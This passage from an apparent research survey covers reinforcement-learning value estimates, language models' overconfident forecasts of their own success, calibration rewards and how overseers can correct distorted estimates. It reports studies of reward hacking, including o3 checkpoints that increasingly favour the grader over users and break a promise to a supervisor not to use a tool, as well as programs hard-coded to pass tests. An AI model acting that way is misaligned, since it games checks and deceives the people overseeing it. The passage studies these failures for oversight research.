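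Kim and Oh reduced the need for pessimism by learning from several recorded steps at a time. Their critic's estimates approach the value of a mixture of the agent's policy and the recorded one. This mixture stays closer to the data, so a small α is enough. On 15 datasets of simulated running and walking, their method averaged 83, compared with 67 for CQL. When they fine-tuned agents trained with CQL, a larger α caused a larger initial drop in performance. Cal-QL avoided the drop but improved slowly, while their method either avoided it or recovered quickly.

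In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied Cal-QL to robot models that take images and language as input. Before fine-tuning, they let the robot act, added the resulting trajectories to the recorded data, and trained the conservative critic on both. They report that success rates rose by 79 percentage points in total and that the method beat earlier reinforcement learning methods by 10%.

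Cal-QL's advantage is less reliable when developers discard the recorded data before fine-tuning. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this on six robot tasks. Their method uses a fading KL penalty in the policy's loss to keep the policy close to its pretrained version, and retains little or none of the critic's pessimism.

| Method | Average early drop in success rate | Final success rate |
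|---|---|---|
| CQL | 38.5 points | 61.7% |
| Cal-QL | 34.5 points | 69.2% |
| ANCHOR | 11.7 points | 95.7% |

These results suggest that the wrong scale is not the only cause of the early loss. When Cho and colleagues penalised the critic for moving away from its pretrained values, its estimates changed more slowly but performance still collapsed. They also tested three warning signs based on the critic's values, including how sharply the estimates changed, but none reliably predicted a collapse. An overseer therefore can't assume that stable estimates mean stable behaviour, although the researchers do not rule out the critic as a contributing cause.

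Other comparisons are mixed. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with Cal-QL improved policies more often than two alternatives, and that fine-tuning with IQL made almost all of them worse. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of method as a setting to tune, because no method is best in every environment.

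### Why the two errors do not cancel

Overestimation grows as an agent searches harder for actions with high estimates. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) saw this in *OGPO* when they fine-tuned robot policies with a powerful optimiser. The policies exploited errors in the critic, especially when it worked from images. In one test, policies improved when the critic received exact positions but not when it received images.

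Deliberate pessimism, by contrast, grows with distance from the data. It cancels the overestimation only if the two are the same size. Suppose a robot compares equally good routes, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The designer subtracts twice the critics' disagreement, which is 0.25 for routes similar to recorded ones and 1.5 for unfamiliar ones. The table shows the average error in the chosen route's estimate.

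| Routes compared | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.06 | −2.44 |
| 10 | +1.04 | −1.46 |
| 100 | +2.01 | −0.49 |
| 1,000 | +2.74 | +0.24 |

When the agent compares two familiar routes, the errors almost cancel. The same penalty leaves the estimate 2.74 too high when the agent searches 1,000 familiar routes, and 2.44 too low when it compares two unfamiliar ones. Training can change both the number of routes searched and their familiarity at once, since an agent that optimises harder may also move further from its data.

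An overseer who knows how a shaping reward or a harm penalty works can tell whether it raises or lowers the value estimate. When a critic combines deliberate pessimism with ordinary errors, the overseer can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low unless a proven bound applies. The critics in language-model training likewise overrated some answers and underrated others.

Patil and colleagues found that the critics' estimates swung widely between too high and too low within a single training run. At early, middle and late stages, they ran the robot policy 32 times and compared the estimates with the returns it earned.

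They addressed this by making the policy update cautious and leaving the critics' training target unpenalised. The policy changes only if every critic estimates that an action is better than average, or every critic estimates that it is worse. The update then uses the smallest of their advantage estimates. For example, if two critics estimate an action's advantage at +1 and +0.4, the update uses +0.4, but if they estimate it at +1 and −0.2, the update uses 0. With this rule, the estimates settled closer to the measured returns.

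## What language models say about their own chances of success

An overseer of a deployed language model usually has no critic to consult, because developers either train the model without one or discard the critic after training. To forecast whether a task will succeed, the overseer can ask the model, train a small classifier on its internal activations, or run the task many times and count the successes. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models that forecast their own results on coding tasks usually overestimated their chances. Developers can correct much of this error by rewarding accurate forecasts, but the model then learns to predict whether its work will pass the check used in training, and work that passes may still not be what the user wants.

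### Asking, probing and sampling

A model asked for its chance of success generates a number such as "70%" the same way it generates any other text, so training can change the number without changing how likely the model is to succeed.

A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. Researchers record activations for many questions, then fit a classifier, often just a weighted sum, to distinguish the questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The probe measures how much the activations reveal about success, even if the model's output doesn't include that information. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after models of 7 to 70 billion parameters had processed a question but before they generated any text. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other tests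 of knowledge, and they predicted which answers would be correct better than the models' stated confidence did.

Long reasoning makes this signal harder to read. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting ranked a success above a failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A nonlinear probe raised this to 76%, but nonlinear probes lost more accuracy than linear ones when predicting a success rate.

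Repeated sampling measures the success rate directly. With 32 attempts, the standard error is at most 9 percentage points. This takes about 32 times the compute of a single attempt, and someone must be able to check each result. Without a checker, the overseer can only count how often the attempts agree, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares language models' forecasts of their own success with their results over repeated attempts at tasks in a computer terminal. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

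Researchers score such forecasts in four main ways:

- Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate.
- Expected calibration error puts similar forecasts into groups and averages the gap between forecast and success rate across the groups.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.

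A model that succeeds on 30% of tasks and always forecasts 30% has a calibration error of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5. Its forecasts are right on average but can't be used to predict which tasks the model will fail.

### Forecasts before the work starts

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Each model attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The agent made one estimate before the attempt, when it could read the code but not run it, and others after seeing the finished change. For the estimates in the last column, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before estimating.

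| Model | True success rate | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The early forecasts had calibration errors of 0.35, 0.77 and 0.38. Their Brier scores were 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34, worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 an agent would have got by always stating its model's true success rate. The forecasts may still have contained some information about which tasks would fail, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

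Models also overestimated their success on short tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for forecasts on 1,140 Python problems. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, although most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones, but the other two families showed no trend. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the problem before giving its forecast.

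Experiencing failure only partly corrected the models' forecasts. Barkan and colleagues also offered each model nine problems in a row, chosen so that the model could solve half of them. The model gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. It could decline any problem, and it saw the result of each one it attempted. On the ninth problem, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

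Suvarna and colleagues found smaller errors in the stronger model. Their two benchmarks contain 100 and 89 terminal tasks, and the second is harder.

| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overconfidence | Success rate, harder set | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

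All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but not by as much as their success rates fell.

A model can be fairly well calibrated about its answers and still misjudge long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.14 on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), but 0.38 in predictions made before the SWE-bench Pro tasks. On *ConfidenceBench*, the later Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.07 with similar accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.34.

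Agents can overestimate how long a task will take them. *AgentTime* (2026) compared forecast and actual running times on 222 tasks. The median forecast was 15 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but their median actual times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes respectively. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that overestimates its chances of success will also underestimate the time it needs.

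### Forecasts during and after the attempt

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents' forecasts of their own success improve as they see more of a task. They asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more so. The Sonnet models' forecasts at first distinguished successes from failures better, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. Later their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they would fail too, and their forecasts ended up distinguishing the two less well than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

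In Kaddour and colleagues' study, forecasts fell instead. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a run, the average forecast dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. This reduced the calibration errors. But average confidence in successful runs stayed within five percentage points of average confidence in failed ones, so an overseer who stopped every run with a falling forecast would stop runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

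The two studies' results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked models about their own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to review a partial run and look for signs of confusion.

Agents' confidence may distinguish successful runs from failed ones only near the end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' confidence at the final step with their average over the first 70% of the run. Confidence rose by 15 points in successful runs and fell by 6 in failed ones, and the two groups diverged late in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper attributes this to agents repeatedly changing their approach, so that early confidence often refers to a plan they later drop.

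Agents can also misjudge what has just happened. In one example from *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), an agent had to clean a stain with a mop and then sit down. It dropped the mop while the stain was still there and reported with 99% confidence that its progress had not changed.

Seeing the finished work did not clearly improve the forecasts either. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success before the attempt, noting that the right name for a browser setting would be hard to find. After reading a plausible-looking change, it raised the forecast to 82%, but the change failed. Across all tasks, each of the three models' early forecasts ranked successes above failures slightly more often than its later ones did, though the differences could be due to chance.

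Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their forecasts but did not always make them more informative. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 12 points on tasks it failed and 11 on tasks it completed, which brought its average forecast closer to its actual success rate but did not improve how well the forecasts ranked successes above failures. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell by 16 and 8 points, so they may have become better at identifying failures. Some failures may be hard for any method to predict. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes failures on SWE-bench Verified as largely silent and hard to foresee.

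### How training raises stated confidence

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 report described an early case of post-training making a well-calibrated model less calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. Later research has examined which parts of training cause this, and two kinds of reward matter most.

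Training with a reward model based on human preferences can make a language model overstate its confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared two models trained this way with their earlier versions. The earlier versions stated a wide range of confidence levels, while the trained ones mostly stated high ones. The study also found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. Suppose the reward is the quality of the answer plus b·q, where q is the stated confidence and b is a small positive number. The model then gets the highest reward by stating 100% confidence every time, even if only half its answers are right.

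The second is a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence has no effect on this reward, so nothing in training keeps it accurate. The model gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and it loses nothing by guessing wrong instead of admitting ignorance. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with such a reward and tested it on competition problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and became almost the same for every answer. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes, developers have to train for calibration, because rewarding correctness does not produce it.

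### Paying for accurate forecasts

Damani and colleagues added the accuracy of the forecast to the reward. The model writes an answer and a probability q that the answer is correct, and earns

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

To see why an honest forecast earns the most, suppose the answer is correct with probability p. The average squared error is

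p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term once it has chosen its answer. The term (q − p)² is never negative and is 0 only when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% gives an average error of 0.24, stating 90% gives 0.33, and stating 100% gives 0.40.

The reward must also not encourage bad answers that are easy to forecast. If it scored only the forecast, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state a 0% chance of being correct and get a perfect score. When the reward includes both terms, a model that forecasts honestly gets p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, where p is the probability that its answer is correct. This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

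The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but it lacks this property because its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed needed paragraphs from many of the questions so that the model would often lack evidence. They trained other copies on mathematics. They then tested each copy on the kind of problem it was trained on and on several unrelated datasets.

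| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, unrelated data | Calibration error, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
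| Mathematics: calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The right-or-wrong reward reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA by raising the model's accuracy toward its confidence, which was already too high. The forecasts themselves did not get better, since the model's calibration error of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are exactly what a model with its 63% accuracy would get by always stating 100% confidence. On unrelated data, its accuracy barely changed and the calibration error grew.

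The calibration reward raised the AUROC on HotpotQA to 0.69, so the forecasts also became more informative. Changing the reward reduced error more than changing the prompt did. When the researchers asked the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis. A linear probe on the right-or-wrong model had an error of 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on unrelated data.

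Calibration only partly carried over to new kinds of questions. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right. The benefit does not seem limited to one model, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in three other small models. Rewards for correctness alone made them overconfident, and rewards with a squared-error term generally left them better calibrated.

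*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* points out that when a model writes its confidence as text, the numbers still tend to fall on only a few values. Its method instead reads the confidence from inside the model, so that training can adjust the number directly, much as it adjusts a value head.

Agents need to forecast how a whole task will end rather than whether one answer is right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B stated its confidence at every step of household tasks in a text game, and each estimate was scored against the final outcome. Across four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but the agent still completed about 20% of tasks.

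Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts took more steps than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and a model that always stated 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error. But the forecasts also became more informative early in a task. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

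Hathidara then separated two skills that a single score combines. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, even at the first step, where the untrained agent's default forecast had been 50% for every task. It did not reliably get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although it improved somewhat in the first few steps of a second text game.

### Whose success the forecast describes

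A model's forecast may reflect how hard a question is for models in general more than what that model can do. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models on six benchmarks. Once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. Mathematics was an apparent exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problems before judging whether they could. If this holds for agent tasks too, an overseer can't compare two models' forecasts to decide which is better suited to a job.

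The model's forecast also depends on how success is checked. The calibration reward compares the forecast with the checker's result, so the reward is highest when the model forecasts its probability of passing the check. In the earlier example, 95% of hard-coded programs pass the tests but only 10% work, so the model would learn to forecast 95%, just as a critic would.

A model might also come to treat a high score as the goal of the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, while the second copy's documents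 reversed these preferences. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader.

On average across 14 coding evaluations, versions from later in training sided more with the grader, whether the conflict in the documents was with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict was between two of these other authorities, the results changed little over training. The trend toward the grader was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

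Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

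If a model acts on what it believes the grader wants, its answer to "Will this succeed?" might also be a forecast of the grader's verdict. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, because they measured the models' actions and never compared stated forecasts with results. A model could choose the action the grader prefers and still predict accurately that the user will be unhappy with it. Their evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks.

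Researchers could test the idea directly by choosing tasks where outputs often pass the check without meeting the user's goal, and asking the model for a separate probability of each outcome. For the hard-coded programs, a model that distinguished the two would forecast a 95% chance of passing the check and a 10% chance of meeting the goal, while a model that was only predicting its score would forecast 95% for both.

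## Correcting the estimate

How an overseer can correct a distorted value estimate depends on where the missing information is. If a designer added a known term to the reward, such as a potential, the overseer can remove it with simple arithmetic. If the added term depends on what the agent will do, as a penalty does, the overseer needs a second estimate, of how much penalty the agent will incur. If the trained objective never contained the outcome, someone has to observe that outcome, because it can't be calculated from the existing estimate.

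### Adding back known terms

Write V_R(s) for the expected task reward from state s and V′(s) for the value under the trained objective. Three of the distortions in earlier sections then have simple corrections:

- Potential-based shaping: V_R(s) = V′(s) + Φ(s)
- Harm penalty: V_R(s) = V′(s) + λ·V_C(s), where V_C is the expected future cost
- KL penalty: V_R(s) = V′(s) + β·K(s), where K is the expected sum of the remaining log-ratios

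For the delivery robot on route A, these corrections give 3 + 6 = 9 with shaping and 7 + 4 × 0.5 = 9 with the vase penalty. For the robot whose reference policy picks each route half the time, the KL correction gives 8.62 + 0.11 = 8.73.

The shaping correction is the only one that needs no prediction, and only if every trip ends in a state with potential 0. Otherwise the overseer must also subtract the expected discounted potential of the final state. For example, the robot that learned to give up at the customer's gate has an estimate of 3.5 at the depot. Adding the depot's potential of 6 gives 9.5, which implies a 95% chance of delivery even though the robot never delivers. Subtracting the gate's potential, which is also 9.5, gives the correct value of 0.

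If the potential changes during training, the overseer has to add back the one the critic learned from. Suppose the depot's potential has just dropped from 6 to 4 and the critic still outputs 3. Adding the old potential gives the correct value, 9, but adding the new one gives 7. When the critic is halfway through adjusting to the new potential, adding either one gives the wrong value.

For a harm penalty, the designer knows λ but has to estimate V_C, and λ multiplies any error in that estimate, so corrections are least reliable for the heaviest penalties. If the overseer thinks the robot breaks 0.4 vases per trip on route A when it really breaks 0.5, the corrected value is 8.6 instead of 9. If λ were 40 and no other route were open, the robot's estimate would be 9 − 20 = −11, and with the same mistake the corrected value would be −11 + 16 = 5 instead of 9.

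With a KL penalty, a program can calculate the log-ratio of every token the model has already written, but V′ depends on the tokens still to come. An overseer could estimate the penalty on those tokens by having the model finish the response many times. But the overseer could also measure the task reward directly from the finished responses, and so would have little reason to correct the model's value estimate.

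Entropy bonuses, which reward an agent for acting less predictably, distort the value in the opposite direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the value under such a bonus as

V_soft(s) = E[Q_soft(s, a) − α log π(a|s)]

where α sets the size of the bonus. If the robot tosses a coin between its two routes and α is 1, the bonus is 0.69 and the estimate is 8.5 + 0.69 = 9.19. The robot delivers 85% of its parcels but appears to deliver 92%. Q_soft leaves out the bonus for the current action and includes it for all later ones, so the amount to subtract depends on whether the critic outputs V or Q.

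Compensation for shutdown requires information from outside the agent's value estimate:

V_R(s) = V′(s) − (expected compensation) + (expected task reward after a stop)

In the earlier courier example, this gives 9 − 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. When the robot earns a fixed reward for stormy days, an overseer also needs outside information about deliveries during a storm. An overseer needs outside information about programs that pass their tests without working, too.

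### A separate head for the task reward

A designer can avoid much of this arithmetic by training the agent on R′ and fitting an extra value head to the task reward R. The extra head learns with the usual temporal-difference update, using the actual next state even if an overseer caused it. For a compensated robot that people stop half the time, the main head outputs 9 and the extra head learns 4.5. If a courier finishes some of the deliveries, the record has to continue after the robot stops so that the extra head counts those deliveries.

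To forecast the result of a choice, the head should store each result under the action the agent chose, even when it was forced to take another. In the Simulation-Oversight task, the head would store the −3 from a forced abort under "exploit". The agent must not use this head, or any other forecast that includes interruptions, to choose its actions.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a general version of this idea. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, the value is the same weighted sum of component values:

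Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Each component, including the entropy bonus, had its own output, and the policy was still trained on the total. A KL penalty could also have its own output.

Decomposition made some errors visible. In a simulated moon landing, the forecasts for most components matched the results, but the forecast for the landing reward went flat after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before giving that reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. Adding a timer to the agent's observations improved the forecast. The forecast for the crash penalty sometimes rose above 0, which is impossible for a penalty. Capping it at 0 made it easier to interpret without affecting how well the agent learned.

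Deliberate pessimism can also work badly when the value is split into components. Suppose one critic predicts a reward of 9 and a penalty of −3, for a total of 6, and another predicts 8 and −1, for a total of 7. Taking the lower prediction for each component gives 8 − 3 = 5, which is below both totals. MacGlashan and colleagues' first version did this and performed significantly worse than an ordinary agent. They then took all components from whichever critic had the lower total, and used a method that reduces conflicts between the components' updates. This version slightly outperformed the ordinary agent across eight control tasks. But in the example, the new rule selects the critic with the higher reward prediction, so a pessimistic total can still include an optimistic reward prediction.

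*VaDar* (2026) avoids that selection by averaging ten critics, each with a head for completing the task and a head for safety cost. The safety head learns from −5 times the cost at each step, so dividing its output by −5 gives the expected discounted cost. The task head learns from a capped target, so an overseer would have to allow for the cap when reading its output.

Other designs only partly separate the reward. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) trains one critic for reward and one for safety cost, but the reward critic still includes the entropy bonus. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives every reward component its own head.

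A head that predicts an average can hide rare, severe failures. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a head for losses in the worst cases, alongside heads for energy, average loss and delay, in a wireless image-transmission system. Under the strongest radio attack tested, the average loss in the worst 10% of runs was about 0.42, slightly above the limit of 0.40.

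### What separate heads have achieved

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared separate and shared heads directly in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise step by step, and their critic predicts the final reward from the unfinished image. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three rewards at once, with either one head per reward or a single head for all three. The table shows the average reward each version reached.

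| Reward | Separate heads | Shared head |
|---|---|---|
| Image matches the prompt (CLIP) | 0.290 | 0.280 |
| Predicted human preference (HPSv2.1) | 0.344 | 0.314 |
| Objects and layout are correct (GenEval) | 0.499 | 0.424 |

Separate heads did better on all three, by 3%, 10% and 18%. This is evidence that they help training, but Liang and colleagues did not test how accurate the heads' forecasts were.

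The same experiments show a limit of reward decomposition. When trained only on GenEval, the model learned to leave out backgrounds, because GenEval does not score them. A head for GenEval would correctly predict a high score for such images. Adding the human-preference reward delayed the problem, but enough training could still bring it back.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs from Sparse Episode Outcomes*, trained a robot critic with one head that outputs the probability of success and another that predicts how many steps remain. The second head learns only from successful attempts. In one recorded run, the probability fell sharply when the robot missed a grasp, then rose again while a human corrected the robot. In three two-armed tasks, such as putting a marker in a pouch and zipping it, the best versions of their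 method raised success rates from 36% to 92%, from 44% to 88%, and from 12% to 38%.

The success head predicts whether the robot will succeed without human help. If a person intervenes, only the part of the episode after the last intervention gets a success or failure label. This keeps the robot from getting credit for a human's work, but it also removes some of the robot's failures from the data. In the experiments, people intervened in about half of the failing attempts.

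Suppose the robot would succeed alone on 36 of 100 attempts, and people take over in 32 of the 64 failing ones and complete them. From the starting position, the critic has labels only for the other 68 attempts, 36 successes and 32 failures, so it would learn a success rate of 53%. The robot's own rate is 36%, and the rate with human help is 68%. An overseer would have to label the intervened attempts as failures to get the robot's own rate, or by their final result to get the rate with human help. Fang and colleagues do not report how well calibrated their head is.

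Separate heads also estimate values only for the current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues note that changing the weights on the components does not show what an agent would do after retraining with those weights. Suppose a robot trained without a vase penalty takes route A, and its heads output 9 for deliveries and 0.5 for breakages. Recombining them with λ = 4 gives 7, which is correct for a robot that stays on route A. A robot retrained with this penalty would switch to route B, where the correct outputs are 8 and 0.

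### Ranked safety heads

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses separate heads to make safety take priority over the task. The agent proposes an action and can wait for a human to approve it. Five heads score its behaviour, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
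3. Truthfulness: +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve other goals, based on attainable utility preservation.
5. Task reward, which must have a fixed limit B.

Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A strict lexicographic ranking has no single expected value when the heads can vary continuously, because no one number can preserve the order. But Nayebi implements the ranking as a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights, so it has a single value, though that value is a very poor forecast of task performance.

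For the delivery robot, B is 10. If irreversible actions score −0.5 or lower on the low-impact head, weights of 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. A robot that waits, tells the truth and has no side effects then has a value of

100 + 0 + 60 + 0 + (task reward) = 160 + (task reward)

Route A is worth 169 and certain failure is worth 160. If the critic's estimate for Route A is off by just 1%, the error is 1.7, as large as the effect of a 17-percentage-point change in the delivery rate. A false statement lowers the value by 120, so an estimate of 163 could mean a 30% chance of delivery with no risk of a falsehood, or a 90% chance of delivery with a 5% risk of one.

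A stricter ranking makes this worse. Nayebi proves that, in the one-step version, the probability of acting without approval, lying or causing irreversible effects is at most C·ε, where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With the weights above, perfect planning and an error of at most 0.1 in the combined utility, the bound is 13%. Doubling the four safety weights lowers it to 3%, but also raises the value of certain failure from 160 to 320, so the task accounts for an even smaller part of the total.

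The overseer should therefore read only the task head. In Nayebi's design, this head accounts for shutdowns because its score includes the outcomes when the human refuses an action. Nayebi gives proofs rather than experiments, and the guarantees depend on learning every head accurately.

### Estimating one policy from another's records

An extra head learns from what the current agent does. When the only records come from a different policy, for example because trying the new one would be dangerous, off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how the new policy would perform. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews the main methods.

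The simplest method, importance sampling, gives each recorded result a weight:

ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

Here μ is the policy that produced the records and π is the policy to evaluate. The average of ρ times the return is an unbiased estimate of π's value, provided that μ has some chance of taking any action that π might take.

Suppose human drivers made 100 trips, 20 on route A and 80 on route B, and delivered 18 and 64 parcels. The robot will always take route A. Trips on route A get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and trips on route B get 0, so the estimate is

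(18 × 10 × 5) / 100 = 9

This estimate is right, but by luck. Its standard error over samples of 100 recorded trips is 1.9, compared with 0.3 for 100 trips by the robot itself, so the records are about as informative as two or three of the robot's own trips.

The method can also correct for interruptions. Suppose an overseer stopped the robot at random on half of 100 recorded trips, and the robot delivered 45 parcels on the other half. The overseer now plans to stop it on only 10% of trips. Each uninterrupted trip gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so with a reward of 10 per parcel, the forecast is 45 × 10 × 1.8 / 100 = 8.1 per trip. These weights work because the overseer chose which trips to stop at random. If the overseer had mostly stopped trips that were going badly, the weights would have to reflect that.

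For a task with many decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step, and its variance can grow exponentially. In an example from Yin and colleagues, an agent moves left or right around a ring. The old policy goes right with probability η and the new one with probability 1 − η. After H steps the variance of the weight is A^H − 1, where

A = (η³ + (1 − η)³) / (η(1 − η))

With η = 0.4, A is about 1.17. Suppose every trip earns 1 at the end whatever the agent does, so the correct estimate is 1. The table shows how many recorded trips importance sampling needs for a standard error of 0.1.

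| Steps per trip | Variance of the weight | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 370 |
| 50 | 2,200 | 220,000 |
| 100 | 5.0 million | 500 million |

The weights average 1 at every length, but on longer trips this average depends on a few very large weights. A typical 100-step trip has 40 moves to the right and a weight of 0.0003. The problem is extreme for language models. If the log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's averages −0.02 per token on recorded responses, a 5,000-token response has a typical weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

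A common refinement weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this does not always reduce variance in tasks of finite length. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) instead compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. This avoids multiplying ratios across time, but the visit rates are hard to estimate.

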